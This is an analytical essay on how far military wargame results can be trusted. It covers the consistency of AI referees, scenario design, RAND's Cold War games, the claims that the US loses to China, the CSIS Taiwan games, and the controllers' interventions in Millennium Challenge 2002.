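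In one case a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll gained 2 for the strength of the arguments, so the move succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using its own judgement on the same move, set the target at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the move failed.

Epstein then had the same AI referee judge all the moves a second time. When it started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it, between 3 and 6 per cent of outcomes changed. When it chose the number freely, 14 to 16 per cent did. With the number chosen freely, replacing Gemini with Anthropic's Opus 5, or the reverse, changed only about three percentage points more of the outcomes than having the same referee judge again, and nine games are too few to be sure even of that difference.

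Under the rulebook, 271 of the 378 moves succeeded. A panel of four AI systems, whose median judgment decided each outcome, reversed 40 of the rulebook's rulings. The reversals went in both directions, so the number of successes rose only to 279. Comparing the totals to see whether the panel was too generous would have missed most of the reversals.

Some of the games' conclusions depended on very few rulings. A new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. This finding rested on 15 rulings, and it changed every time a referee judged the moves again. The finding that the actors adopted a condition on releasing future agents rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every method, and only one repeat run changed it, in a single game.

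Disagreement among the four systems on the panel did not help to identify unreliable rulings. Outcomes changed about as often when the systems nearly agreed as when they were far apart. The systems could also answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

The experiment measures consistency, not accuracy, because nobody knows which moves should have succeeded. A referee will naturally vary less when it starts from a fixed number, even if that number is wrong. Human umpires might be more or less consistent than these systems, and they would normally know much more about the state of the game. The moves also came from a script, so no player could react to a changed ruling. In a live game, one reversal could change what both sides do next, so its effects might spread much further or might fade after a few turns.

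Still, Epstein's count of the rulings behind each conclusion would be useful for any game whose staff keep a log. For example, a claim that drone boats can stop an invasion may depend on three engagements that the same umpire decided on the same afternoon.

### When nobody has a model

Jeremy Sepinsky, the lead wargame designer at CNA, an American research organisation, defends expert judgement on the grounds that there is often no sound model to use instead. With future technology or a new concept, nobody knows which figures to put into a model, so building one only makes a guess look more solid. Experts who argue in the open at least let the players hear the reasons for a ruling. They can also connect things that a model's designers never linked, such as a tactical success and the diplomatic damage it causes.

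Sepinsky also argues that more accurate combat models would improve a game's story very little, because the players' decisions are a larger source of error. Even real decision-makers may act differently in a war than they did in the game. Pellegrino likewise warned against focusing on the umpires' output instead of the players' decisions.

This is a good defence of games about decisions, such as Rubel's example of a game about how headquarters handle reports, but it doesn't support claims about performance, because the game's answer about performance is the umpires' guess, however believable.

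Sepinsky thinks confidence in a ruling should rise with the number of experts and their knowledge. That holds only if the experts have learned from different things. Officers who learned the same theory may agree because they share its mistakes. Verdy du Vernois could find umpires who had been in recent battles, but Pellegrino describes today's experts as people who have practised in peacetime "against a war time theory". He doubts that anyone could really tell him how to repel 20 bombers at sea.

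Another way to check a referee's rules is to have a computer apply them many times. Joseph Chretien, a retired US Army officer, turned his board game about military logistics into a program and ran 1,000 campaigns. In *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?*, Chretien (2026) reports that his first version measured supply routes in a straight line, so convoys drove directly across mountains. Other faults produced "ghost trucks" and artificial stalemates. He learned more from these absurd results than from the final win rates, and he did not intend the program to predict a real war.

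Repetition can therefore reveal the role of luck and rules that interact in ways their designer did not expect. But Chretien found the faults because the results looked wrong. An error that produced believable results would have gone unnoticed through all 1,000 campaigns. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) argue that researchers can detect this kind of hidden bias in an AI player only by comparing the model with something outside it.

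In the missile battle, suppose a program gives the fleet an 80 per cent chance of stopping each missile, or three interceptions per ship on average. After 1,000 runs, its estimate of average losses would be six ships, give or take a tenth of a ship. If the real chance is 53 per cent, the fleet will lose about 14 ships.

The navy would learn more by running the program with every value from two to four interceptions per ship. It would find that its claim of a perfect defence depends on each ship stopping an average of 3.75 missiles, and could then test at sea whether its ships can do that.

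## How much does the scenario decide before play begins?

A referee can only rule on the situation that the scenario provides. In *Political-Military Scenarios* (1967), Harvey DeWeerd, who wrote scenarios at RAND, recalls a game that had no scenario, in which the British player moved his army to Colorado when the Soviet Union threatened Britain.

Players need a starting situation to behave sensibly, but everything the designers fix in advance rules out some results. In the example of the navy with forty drone boats, the designers could keep the same boats, players and referee and still make the boats look formidable or useless by changing any of seven things.

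| What the designers choose | A choice that helps the boats | A choice that hurts them |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2035, when the navy has all forty | 2028, when it has six |
| Forces | Red brings only transports and escorts | Red also brings helicopters that hunt small boats |
| Weapons assumed to exist | The boats' targeting software works | The software is still failing its trials |
| Warning time | Ten days, so the boats are at sea | Two hours, so they are in harbour |
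| Allies | A neighbour lets the boats refuel in its ports | The neighbour stays neutral |
| Permitted aims | Red must land troops | Red may blockade the island instead |
| Stopping point | Play ends when the first landing fails | Play continues until Red sends a second fleet |

The date at which a scenario is set largely determines which weapons the players have. *Scenario Designs*, a RAND guide (deLeon, 1973), advises against a date so near that the news could overtake the game, or so distant that the players cannot imagine the world they are in. The date must also leave the sponsor time to act on the findings. American planners used to set games about a war with China around 2030. They later chose earlier dates because China's forces were improving faster than expected and a Communist Party congress was due in 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In CNAS-Led Taiwan Wargame,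 No Air Superiority, No Quick Win*. The game in that article used only weapons in the Pentagon's spending plans, whereas a game set more than a decade ahead has to include some that exist only on paper.

Opening positions can cause a side heavy losses before anyone has made a decision. In one run of a Taiwan game in 2022, Blue lost an aircraft carrier on its first turn. According to Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* (2022), the standard opening set the carrier's position, so the players had not chosen it.

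The scenario of a game about a technology race may decide in advance what the researcher most wants to learn. In the early 1960s, the political scientist Richard Brody ran a simulation in which students played governments in a world where nuclear weapons were spreading. His scenario had several countries acquire the bomb at the same time. deLeon points out that the bomb did not spread this way in reality, and that scholars who cited the simulation as a warning had overlooked the difference. Brody replied that the literature of the time did not distinguish between countries getting the bomb together and getting it one at a time. But a country five years ahead of its rivals has options that it would not have if it and five others got the bomb at once.

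### Working backwards from the crisis

DeWeerd's main criticism of defence research, in *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction* (1973), was that most scenario writers started with a crisis or war that the user had chosen, then worked backwards, adding whatever politics would make it plausible. DeWeerd wanted them to describe a future world first, including its alliances and military balance, and then ask which crises might arise in it. Doing this for several possible futures could produce a range of scenarios, whereas the usual method produced a single one that the reader had to accept or reject.

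This is hard in practice. The gaming blog A Horse of Peas observes that sponsors nearly always have a problem in mind before they approach a designer, so the designer can only fill in the background. Working backwards from a problem is also reasonable for some purposes. A hospital that wants to test its emergency generator has to begin with a power cut. The test can show whether the generator works, but not how often the power will fail.

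The greater danger is that the sponsor wants a particular outcome as well as a particular starting point. DeWeerd's 1967 paper lists five uses of scenarios and calls one of them, making a chosen weapon or strategy look good, "far more dangerous and objectionable" than those listed before it. deLeon thought this would be fairly easy, because the same director may write the scenario, choose the measures of success and run the control team.

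How likely a scenario seems is a poor guide to how good it is. In 1940 the American officer Matthew Ridgway wrote one in which Japan began a war with a surprise air attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. His colleagues told him this was too improbable to base a manoeuvre on. In 1961, according to William Jones, the Pentagon's gaming agency received proposals for two games, one about a war between China and India and the other about Soviet missiles in Cuba. It rejected both as unrealistic, and both events happened the following year.

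DeWeerd therefore accepted implausible scenarios when the research required them, provided the designers admitted it. Such a scenario can still support conclusions that don't depend on its implausible part. If an invasion begins for a far-fetched reason, a finding about how many missiles a destroyer can carry may still hold, but a finding about why countries invade will not.

### RAND's two Cold War games

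In the mid-1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND built rival games about the confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union, and each group called its own the Cold War Game. Players in the mathematicians' game were quick to use nuclear weapons, while players in the social scientists' game never used them. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery 2021) reconstructs both games from the archives.

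The mathematicians hoped to develop a device for testing real strategies. Their players jointly managed nineteen countries whose simple economies had five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, organise sabotage or go to war, and they could see one another's boards. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted expert judgement to go only into the rules, so that a player would act as "something like an analogue computer". In one early round, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, a "synthetic Middle East", then occupied both. The final round covered about two years of game time and ended in atomic war.

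RAND's social scientists objected that international politics did not work like this. They played their own version four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists on each country played its government. Players could attempt anything, but referees could reject a move that the real government could not make. Moves were secret, though referees might leak them or pass on false information. A "Committee on Nature" introduced events that no government controls, such as famines, technical discoveries and the deaths of leaders. Three State Department officers joined the fourth round, which occupied thirteen people almost full time for a month.

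W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote that the players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the officials they had criticised. Emery concludes that realism engaged the players' emotions and, through them, their moral intuitions, whereas the abstract game let players launch weapons casually.

He may be right, but the two games differed in too many ways to show it. They had different players, rules and referees, one was open and the other secret, and the social scientists played slowly to leave time for argument. Emery himself says it is not certain why the mathematicians' players went nuclear. RAND recorded their two-week game but no longer had a machine that could play the recordings.

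The mathematicians' rules suggest a simpler explanation, because they gave a calculating player a reason to strike first, whatever he felt about it. Emery reprints their table of losses from a hydrogen bomb attack, which he reads as a sign of how tidy and predictable they made nuclear war seem. Under one line of the table, an attack destroyed 50 per cent of the target's capital and 30 per cent of its population and armed forces, but only if nobody had hit the attacker earlier that year or the target the year before. Otherwise the losses fell to 30 per cent of capital and 15 per cent of population and forces. A player who waited for the enemy to strike could therefore kill only half as many people in return. Another line set fixed losses for all cases, so striking first was not always an advantage.

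Later games support part of Emery's case. The social scientists' design became the model for Lincoln Bloomfield's games at MIT. Pauly examined records of 26 such games played between 1958 and 1972 and found that players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, doing so in only two games. But they rarely gave moral reasons for holding back, and talked instead about deterrence, practicality and reputation. Pauly also found elite players more reluctant than others, which suggests that the choice of players also contributed to the difference between RAND's two games.

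Anyone who saw only the mathematicians' game might have concluded that the superpowers would open a crisis with hydrogen bombs. The social scientists' game, played in the same building in the same few years, suggested the opposite. Although both conclusions would have been about how governments behave, the designers' choices could explain much of each result.

### "We lose every time"

The most widely repeated claim based on wargames in recent years is that the United States keeps losing to China. Several people have made this claim about different games.

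In March 2019 David Ochmanek, a RAND analyst and former Pentagon official, told a Washington audience that the US side was badly beaten when it fought Russia and China in RAND's games. Breaking Defense's *US 'Gets Its Ass Handed To It' In Wargames* (2019) took its headline from his remarks. Fox News' *Chilling World War III wargames show US forces crushed by Russia* reports that the Pentagon sponsored many of these games and that RAND set them in what it called Russia's and China's "backyards".

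The Breaking Defense article also proposed a remedy costing about $24 billion a year. A writer on the US Naval Institute's blog objected that games should test plans, "not sell them", and asked why nobody had reported such defeats five or ten years earlier. Ochmanek's work later supported a narrower claim. RAND's *A New Approach for the U.S. Armed Forces* (2024) cites years of wargaming as evidence against one strategy, sending overwhelming force to any part of the world to defeat an enemy.

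The Air Force ran its own series of games. Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, then its deputy chief of staff for strategy, said in a March 2021 interview that by 2018 the trend was "not just that we were losing, but we were losing faster". After the 2018 game, an expert told the service's leaders never to play the scenario again because they knew what would happen. The public cannot be sure what that scenario was, because published accounts differ. Hot Air's *We're going to lose fast* (2021), which quotes the interview, identifies it as a Chinese attack on Taiwan, while Defense News' *A US Air Force war game shows what the service needs* (2021), which also draws on an interview with Hinote that month, places the 2018 game in the South China Sea.

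According to Defense News, the Air Force lost again in a 2019 game about Taiwan, then won in the autumn of 2020 with heavy losses. It won with a hypothetical force that had a new long-range fighter, swarms of cheap drones, and a network that let all the armed services share data. Some of the aircraft were not in the Air Force's plans. The designers also assumed that Taiwan had increased its defence spending and that the United States had strengthened remote airfields across the Pacific. Hinote said that nobody would bother to put the fighters then in production into such a scenario.

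Some of the press reported this game as a defeat. It opened with a Chinese biological attack on American bases and warships, according to NOSI's news digest *'We're going to lose fast'* (2021). The Washington Examiner's *Air Force war game simulation with China ends terribly* describes the same opening, then explains China's "success in the simulation".

The Air Force could cite its defeats as evidence that it needed new aircraft and its victory as evidence of which ones it needed. It had invited congressional staff to help shape the 2020 game and interpret the outcome, and it planned to take the findings to Congress before the budget debates. Hinote credited the new force with cutting losses to about a tenth of those in 2018. But the scenario had also changed, so we cannot tell from the two games how much of the improvement came from the aircraft.

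The phrase "we lose every time" comes from Pete Hegseth. He said on a podcast in November 2024 that the Pentagon had "a perfect record" in its war games against China over the past "10, 12, 15" years, as quoted in Hot Air's *Is the US Military Overmatched?* (2025). He named no particular game in the passage that news outlets repeat. In the same interview he asked listeners to imagine fifteen hypersonic missiles destroying ten American aircraft carriers in the first twenty minutes of a war, according to the transcript in Grabien's *Pete Hegseth*.

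Hegseth was then a television presenter, but he became defence secretary two months later, which gave the remark more authority. In July 2025, RealClearWire's *To Prevail, America Must Get Scrappy* reported that the defence secretary had "admitted" the defeats the previous Sunday, so either he had repeated the claim or an old recording was circulating again.

That December, a New York Times editorial quoted the remark while discussing the "Overmatch brief", a classified Pentagon assessment of China's ability to destroy American aircraft, ships and satellites. The editorial, which the blog Ad Orientem (2025) reposted, calls Hegseth the secretary of defence and does not mention that he spoke before taking the job. The Taipei Times then reported the brief and the remark together as reasons to doubt that the United States could intervene if China invaded Taiwan. But the brief is a review of military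 power, and citing it alongside Hegseth's remark does not make the remark more reliable.

Headlines also tend to omit a game's conditions. The Mitchell Institute, a think tank that belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, ran a game set in 2035 in which two Blue teams had different mixes of aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* reports the institute's conclusion that the Air Force could not repel an invasion of Taiwan if it kept to its current modernisation plans. 19FortyFive covered what seems to be the same game under the headline *A Wargame Just Showed the U.S. Losing Taiwan to China by 2035*. The game was a better way to compare forces than the Air Force's series, because it tested different forces in one scenario, while the series changed both the force and the scenario from year to year.

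### Why the defeats are not a win rate

Even an accurate count of American defeats would not show how often the United States would lose a war. Planners use games to find weaknesses, so they concentrate on situations they expect to be difficult. Suppose a staff games twelve situations once each, and Blue, the American side, loses four. The staff then replays only those four, three times each, to look for a remedy, and Blue loses every time. Blue has now lost 16 of 24 games, or 67 per cent, although it lost in only a third of the situations.

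Secrecy makes the count even less reliable. Senior officers said little in public about how a classified Pacific game at the Naval War College had gone, as The Hill's *War games must yield honest results, or we risk wartime mistakes* complained. The public hears about a classified game mainly when an official chooses to mention it, and an official asking for money has more reason to mention a defeat. In the invented example, the staff could announce only its last twelve games and truthfully say that it had lost all of them.

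What counts as losing is also not obvious, because a side can suffer the heavier losses and still get what it wanted. CIMSEC, an online forum on naval affairs, compared twelve games and studies of a war with China and sorted them into those where China achieved its aims, those where it failed to, and those where the outcome remained contested. One of the twelve, a 2016 RAND study, found that China would have suffered heavier losses than the United States in a war fought in 2015.

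Ochmanek and Hinote worked with these games, so their accounts deserve some weight. They agree that Blue did badly when it fought close to China with the forces it had or was planning to buy, which is good reason to worry about that kind of war. But as with RAND's Baltic games, these results do not show which side has the better technology, because distance, warning time and nearby bases would matter even if both sides had identical weapons.

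### Taiwan games with published assumptions

The best-known public games had a different result, and The New York Sun's *Is the Times' Chinese Triumphalism Fit To Print?* cited one of them in reply to Hegseth. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times and published the game's assumptions in *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023).

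The CSIS wargame was set in 2026. Experts from inside and outside government played the two sides, and each turn covered three and a half days. Most games lasted three or four weeks of game time, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. The designers based the combat rules on analogies with past military operations and on the estimated probability that a given weapon would destroy its target.

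CSIS built a base scenario on the assumptions it thought most likely, then varied them to favour one side or the other, and included a case in which Taiwan fought alone. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops, and Taiwan's economy was devastated. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, puts American losses at 200 aircraft, 20 warships and two aircraft carriers. They could be much higher, and in one run in 2022 the United States lost 700 aircraft in three weeks.

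Cancian and colleagues found that the successful defence of Taiwan depended on the island's own troops resisting and on American forces joining the fighting directly and quickly. Sending weapons, as NATO countries did for Ukraine, would not work, because China could isolate the island for weeks or months. The United States also had to use its bases in Japan and hit the Chinese fleet with large numbers of long-range missiles.

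These conditions are more useful than the number of victories. CSIS decided how many times to play each version, so the 24 runs are not a random sample of possible wars. But a reader who doubts that Japan would allow the use of its bases can tell which results to discount. Nobody outside the Pentagon can do this with the classified games, whose "assumptions and even results are not transparent", according to the CSIS report as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

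Changing what China is allowed to attempt changes the problem the players face. In an invasion game, the defenders have to sink a fleet before it lands enough troops, while in a blockade game they have to get fuel through before the power stations stop, and each escort they send may start a larger war. *Lights Out?*, published by the CSIS team in July 2025, describes 26 plays of a game about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. In some, the designers fixed how far each side could escalate, and in others the players decided. Energy supply was Taiwan's weakest point, and players had difficulty keeping the conflict limited.

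The same researchers ran games about nuclear escalation, and The Republic of Agora (2024) reproduces their report. The teams playing China faced defeat on Taiwan in twelve games and recommended using nuclear weapons in seven, three of which ended in a global catastrophe. The researchers warn that "the probability of nuclear use cannot be inferred from these results". The CSIS count includes only games in which China's invasion was already failing, so the contrast with Pauly's two games in 26 doesn't show that governments have become more reckless.

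Critics say the public games taught little and left out a lot. The Hoover Institution's *America's China Strategy Has a Credibility Problem* argues that a group of widely reported Taiwan games revealed nothing new about China or about weaknesses in the American arsenal. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American games concentrate on invasion and count ships and missiles, but rarely cover what surrender terms Taiwan would accept or how China would govern the island afterwards. The blockade game addresses part of this criticism, but not the part about politics.

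### Deterrence and missile stocks

Timothy Heath, a RAND researcher, thinks combat games are useful for military questions but should not be used to study deterrence. To test whether a fleet can survive near Taiwan, designers need information about ships, missiles and aircraft, and the reason for the war hardly matters. But a leader deciding whether to start the war would also consider the economy, domestic politics, allies and what might happen afterwards, and leaving any of these out of the game could change the decision.

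Designers usually try to make a scenario realistic by copying the present world and adding a crisis. Heath argues that this creates a contradiction, because the present world is at peace and has many reasons to stay that way. A sudden crisis over Taiwan does not remove those reasons, so the designers have to ignore them and assume that China has already decided to invade, as CSIS did. A game that starts from this assumption cannot show what would have stopped China from invading.

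The Air Force's 2020 game had the same problem. After seeing the American positions, the officer commanding Red at first declined to invade because he did not think it would be rational for China. The Air Force wanted to play out the war, so the invasion went ahead. Hinote considered the refusal a breakthrough. It hints that the new force might deter an attack, but it came from one American officer who had none of a Chinese leader's reasons to go to war.

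Heath would base a scenario's politics on wars that great powers have fought. Such wars usually followed years of growing hostility, drew in many countries, and lasted longer than military experts expected. A war that began near Taiwan might therefore spread around the world, and Japan might do much more than its present laws suggest. *Science-Based Scenario Design* (Heath and Lane 2019) had already proposed using social scientists' findings about conflict this way. Heath admits that the past is an imperfect guide. It is especially imperfect here because no two great powers with large nuclear arsenals have fought a full-scale war.

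Vermilion China's *Struggling Through the Problem Set* disputes that the politics can be studied separately from the fighting, because what leaders can demand or refuse depends on how the campaign is going. A government in Taipei whose army is holding the beaches will consider different terms from one whose army has run out of ammunition. This is a good reason to include combat in a political game, but it does not overcome Heath's objection to games in which the decision to invade is made before play begins.

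Heath himself quotes a better defence of combat games from a wargame designer at CNA, who thinks it hardly matters which war people play or who wins, and that the useful part is "what's exposed along the way". Shortages are the clearest example. After running a Taiwan exercise for members of Congress, Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick of the Center for a New American Security told a House committee that the United States would run out of its preferred munitions in the early days of a war.

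A finding that Blue would run short of missiles needs fewer assumptions than a prediction of victory or defeat. Officials can look up the number of missiles in stock, and the shortage would matter whether Blue won or lost. The scenario still affects the finding, because it determines how long the war lasts and how many targets there are. Analysts can test how much this matters by dividing the stock by different rates of fire. If Blue has 400 missiles and fires 50 a day, they last eight days. To make them last a month, Blue would have to cut its rate of fire by almost three quarters.

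Real wars can use up stocks just as quickly. By September 2026 the war with Iran had consumed 65 per cent of America's Patriot interceptors, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, according to an Associated Press report cited in Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026). The forecast about Taiwan concerned a different weapon and a different war, so this figure does not confirm it. But the Pentagon was left holding back interceptors that it would also need against China, and a game that assumed full stocks would now start with too many interceptors.

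## What did controllers do in Millennium Challenge 2002, and what did the exercise show?

Millennium Challenge 2002 was an American military exercise in which Red sank much of Blue's fleet within minutes. The controllers then restored the ships and scripted more and more of what followed, and Blue won. People have used the exercise to argue both that a new American way of fighting worked and that an enemy with speedboats and ordinary missiles could defeat the US Navy.

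Congress ordered the exercise, and US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran it from 24 July to 15 August. It cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 people. Troops, ships and aircraft operated at nine sites in the United States while players at 17 other locations fought a simulated war using 42 linked computer models, so it was both a live exercise and a wargame.

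The organisers set the exercise in 2007. A rogue general controlled the south of a Middle Eastern country whose government was too weak to stop him, and his troops held disputed islands in the Strait of Hormuz. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led Blue's 350 players. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue general and led Red's 90 players.

The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information and faster decisions could end a war quickly and at low cost. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002) sets out the hypothesis that Blue, an American force in 2007, should be able to win rapidly against a determined enemy if it had a standing headquarters staff, an "operational net assessment" and "effects-based operations". The staff would be in place before any crisis began. The assessment would cover the enemy's politics, economy and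 society as well as his forces. Blue would use both to conduct effects-based operations, which combine military, diplomatic and economic pressure to change what an enemy does.

A lot of money depended on the answer. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) explains that the new approach required much more equipment per soldier, so a fixed budget would pay for fewer soldiers.

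### Unified Vision and the promise of free play

Van Riper had played Red for the command before. In Unified Vision 2001 he led a landlocked regional power, and at a crucial point control told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles. Blue's commander had never known where they were, but control assumed that future American sensors would find them, according to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. The command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated effects-based operations. But control's assumption was not evidence that the sensors, or any concept relying on them, would work.

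When Van Riper complained, officials promised him that the next year's event would be "a free play and honest exercise". General William Kernan, the head of the command, repeated the promise to reporters six days before play began, saying that Red "has the ability to win here".

The starting conditions already limited that promise. Van Riper describes them in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), a secret report he finished three days before the exercise ended. The Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive requested it.

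Red had to supply detailed evidence for every capability it wanted, but Blue had weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to field by 2007, including an airborne laser and a ship-launched missile that could shoot down ballistic missiles. The navy expected the first 50 of these missiles in 2008. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more than it would have had even if they had arrived a year early. He reasonably wrote that "absolutely no conclusions should be drawn" from Blue's success at missile defence.

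Control also declared the hours from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. "non-experimental" because it had too few staff to run the game around the clock. During those hours, Red could not begin any significant attack except in response to Blue.

Blue's ships were already in the Gulf when play began. Van Riper had planned to oppose their arrival with mines and missiles fired from merchant ships, but the controllers did not allow it. Starting there helped Blue get its forces into position, though it also put the fleet within Red's reach from the first day.

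### Red strikes first

Blue sent Red eight demands, the last of which was surrender, with a deadline of 27 July. The Bush administration had recently announced a policy of pre-emptive war, so Van Riper expected an attack and decided to strike first.

He sent his most sensitive orders by courier instead of radio, with some couriers on motorcycles, and airfield towers directed aircraft with flashing lights. On 26 July about two-thirds of the planes assigned to the attack flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue did not react. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the signal to attack was a code word in the call to prayer on government radio.

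Red fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats loaded with explosives made suicide attacks. The salvo overwhelmed Aegis, the radar system the fleet used to track and intercept missiles. Van Riper told Zenko that it was over in "five, maybe ten minutes".

Kernan later told Van Riper that he was playing out of character and that the real opponent would never have done this. The strike provides only limited evidence that a weaker state will attack first if it believes an invasion is coming. Van Riper gives detailed reasons for it: the ultimatum, the announced policy, the approaching ships, and two failed attempts to open talks. But he also acknowledges that the organisers could not have let negotiations succeed, because they needed a war. The design had therefore ruled out the main alternative to fighting, and one retired American general made the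 decision to strike.

### Nineteen ships, sixteen or four

In Zenko's account, Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Van Riper had put the number at 16, including only one cruiser. OODA Loop, summarising a later trade-press article, gives 16 as the size of the fleet that Red attacked.

Van Riper's report includes a ship-by-ship assessment by a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface ships. The officer had commanded a group that trained sailors in damage control, so he was well placed to judge whether a damaged ship could keep fighting. He distinguished destroyed ships from those out of action, which may partly explain why the published totals differ. The losses he listed included major warships and four amphibious ships.

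Control ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. It also ruled that several vessels the expert had judged to be out of action were fully operational. Van Riper wrote that control had based its number on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (the JTF, or joint task force, was Blue's overall command). If he is right, control worked out the losses from the fleet Blue needed for the next stage, so the figure of four should not be cited as an estimate of how well the ships would have survived.

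Kernan acknowledged the original result. When a reporter said the Blue fleet had been sunk, he replied, "True, it was." Bell told Zenko that Red had "sunk my damn navy".

### From refloated ships to scripted surrenders

Gary Luck, the retired general who led control, telephoned Kernan with the news. Kernan had troops waiting in North Carolina and California for a live landing, and he told control to refloat the ships. Control later intervened many more times. The main cases below come from Zenko and Van Riper's report.

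| Date | What control did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the strike | Restored the ships | The live landing had to go ahead |
| 28 and 29 July | Rewrote the night rules twice in under eleven hours | It had too few staff to play fully at night |
| From 29 July | Sent orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper | Red's forces in the models had to match the live events |
| 29 July | Had Red expose its air defences to attack | Blue's aircraft and landing force needed a safe corridor |
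| 29 July and 1 August | Barred Red from using chemical weapons | They did not suit the Red general's character; later, Blue's reply would be too secret for the exercise |
| 5 August | Scripted the surrender of two islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |
| 5 to 9 August | Scripted the Red general's location each day until a raid killed him | Blue's sensors had failed to find him |

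The second set of night rules openly favoured Blue. On land, Red could not start a fight at night, "but Blue may". Zenko describes the rule as a ban on attacks by both sides, which does not match the message Van Riper reproduces.

Red's chief of staff, George Utter, was a retired Army colonel and a full-time employee of Joint Forces Command. The exercise director, Brigadier General Jim Smith, was Utter's boss in real life. On the morning of 29 July, Van Riper found Utter giving the staff instructions that differed from his own, according to an Army Times report quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). Van Riper said he gave up command to spare Utter a moral dilemma. He stayed on as an adviser.

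That afternoon, control sent a message setting out how Red was to lose its air defences. In the first phase, Red's missile batteries would switch on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". In the second, control would turn off any surviving batteries. Red also had orders not to shoot at Blue's troop transports, including the V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Van Riper's team had expected to track the V-22 easily because of its large radar signature.

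The ban on chemical weapons is harder to assess because the organisers gave several reasons for it. The exercise director told Van Riper that using nerve gas did not fit the character he was playing. Van Riper replied in his report that, according to the official profile, the character was clearly willing to use it if Blue invaded the mainland. Three days after the first refusal, the controllers cited secrecy instead. Kernan later told reporters that there had not been enough time, since a real force would have waited for the gas to clear and the live troops could not. Any of these reasons might justify a ban, but only the first concerns what a real enemy would do.

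Van Riper is a party to this dispute. He distrusted the concepts before the exercise started, he commanded the side that control overruled, and he says his report's ratings of how much each intervention mattered are subjective. His factual account is more reliable than that might suggest, because he reproduces control's messages, Kernan confirmed several of the interventions, and Van Riper included at least one correction that reduced Red's score.

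### The organisers' case

Kernan defended the exercise at length in a briefing recorded in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He mainly argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as a contest. Kernan wanted to see how a headquarters gathered intelligence, made a decision and passed it down to its units, and whether Blue won mattered little for that purpose. At one stage the controllers forced Bell into a risky raid under severe time pressure because the organisers wanted to watch the staff plan it.

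The use of live forces also limited the exercise. The war in Afghanistan needed many of the same units, and Kernan had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If the landing had waited until Blue had actually defeated Red's defences, thousands of troops would have missed their training and Congress would not have got the live event it had ordered. Kernan said he regretted using the words "free play", since every exercise is constrained by time, space and equipment. He also conceded that, from Red's position, "an awful lot" of Van Riper's criticism was valid.

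But he denied that the organisers had decided the outcome in advance. His deputy, Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, said he wanted to "disabuse anybody of any notion that somehow the books were cooked".

This is a reasonable defence of restoring the ships. Stopping a $250 million event on its fourth day would have wasted most of it, and *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a sceptical account on the naval blog Naval Gazing, points out that organisers often reset an exercise after an early Red victory. The defence is weaker for the conclusions that officials drew afterwards, because if winning and losing did not matter, Blue's eventual victory could not be evidence for rapid decisive operations.

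General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that an experiment changes one thing at a time to see what difference it makes, while an exercise is mostly free play. By this stricter definition, Millennium Challenge was not much of an experiment either. It included 11 major concepts, 27 joint initiatives and 46 initiatives from the individual services in one run. No second headquarters fought the same war without the new methods, so there was nothing to compare Blue's performance with.

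### Was the sinking a game artifact?

There are good reasons to doubt that Red would have sunk so many ships in a real attack. Kernan explained that the live amphibious ships had to keep to narrow training lanes near the coast to avoid commercial traffic. When they entered these lanes, the software moved their simulated counterparts to match, so ships that would normally have stayed over the horizon suddenly appeared just off Red's shore. Kernan said Red attacked at about that time.

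The second fault affected the ships' defences. The Navy's model was built for war on the open sea, and when the operators switched it on among simulated airliners and merchant ships, it began attacking them, so the operators had to turn off some of the self-defence systems. As in the earlier example of a fleet under missile attack, losses may rise greatly if each ship can stop slightly fewer missiles.

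Van Riper's report also describes an unrecognised limitation in the linked models that prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down any missile Red had launched from the air. When the naval expert learned of this, he removed every hit by an air-launched missile and reassessed the fleet. Only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, came off his list of losses.

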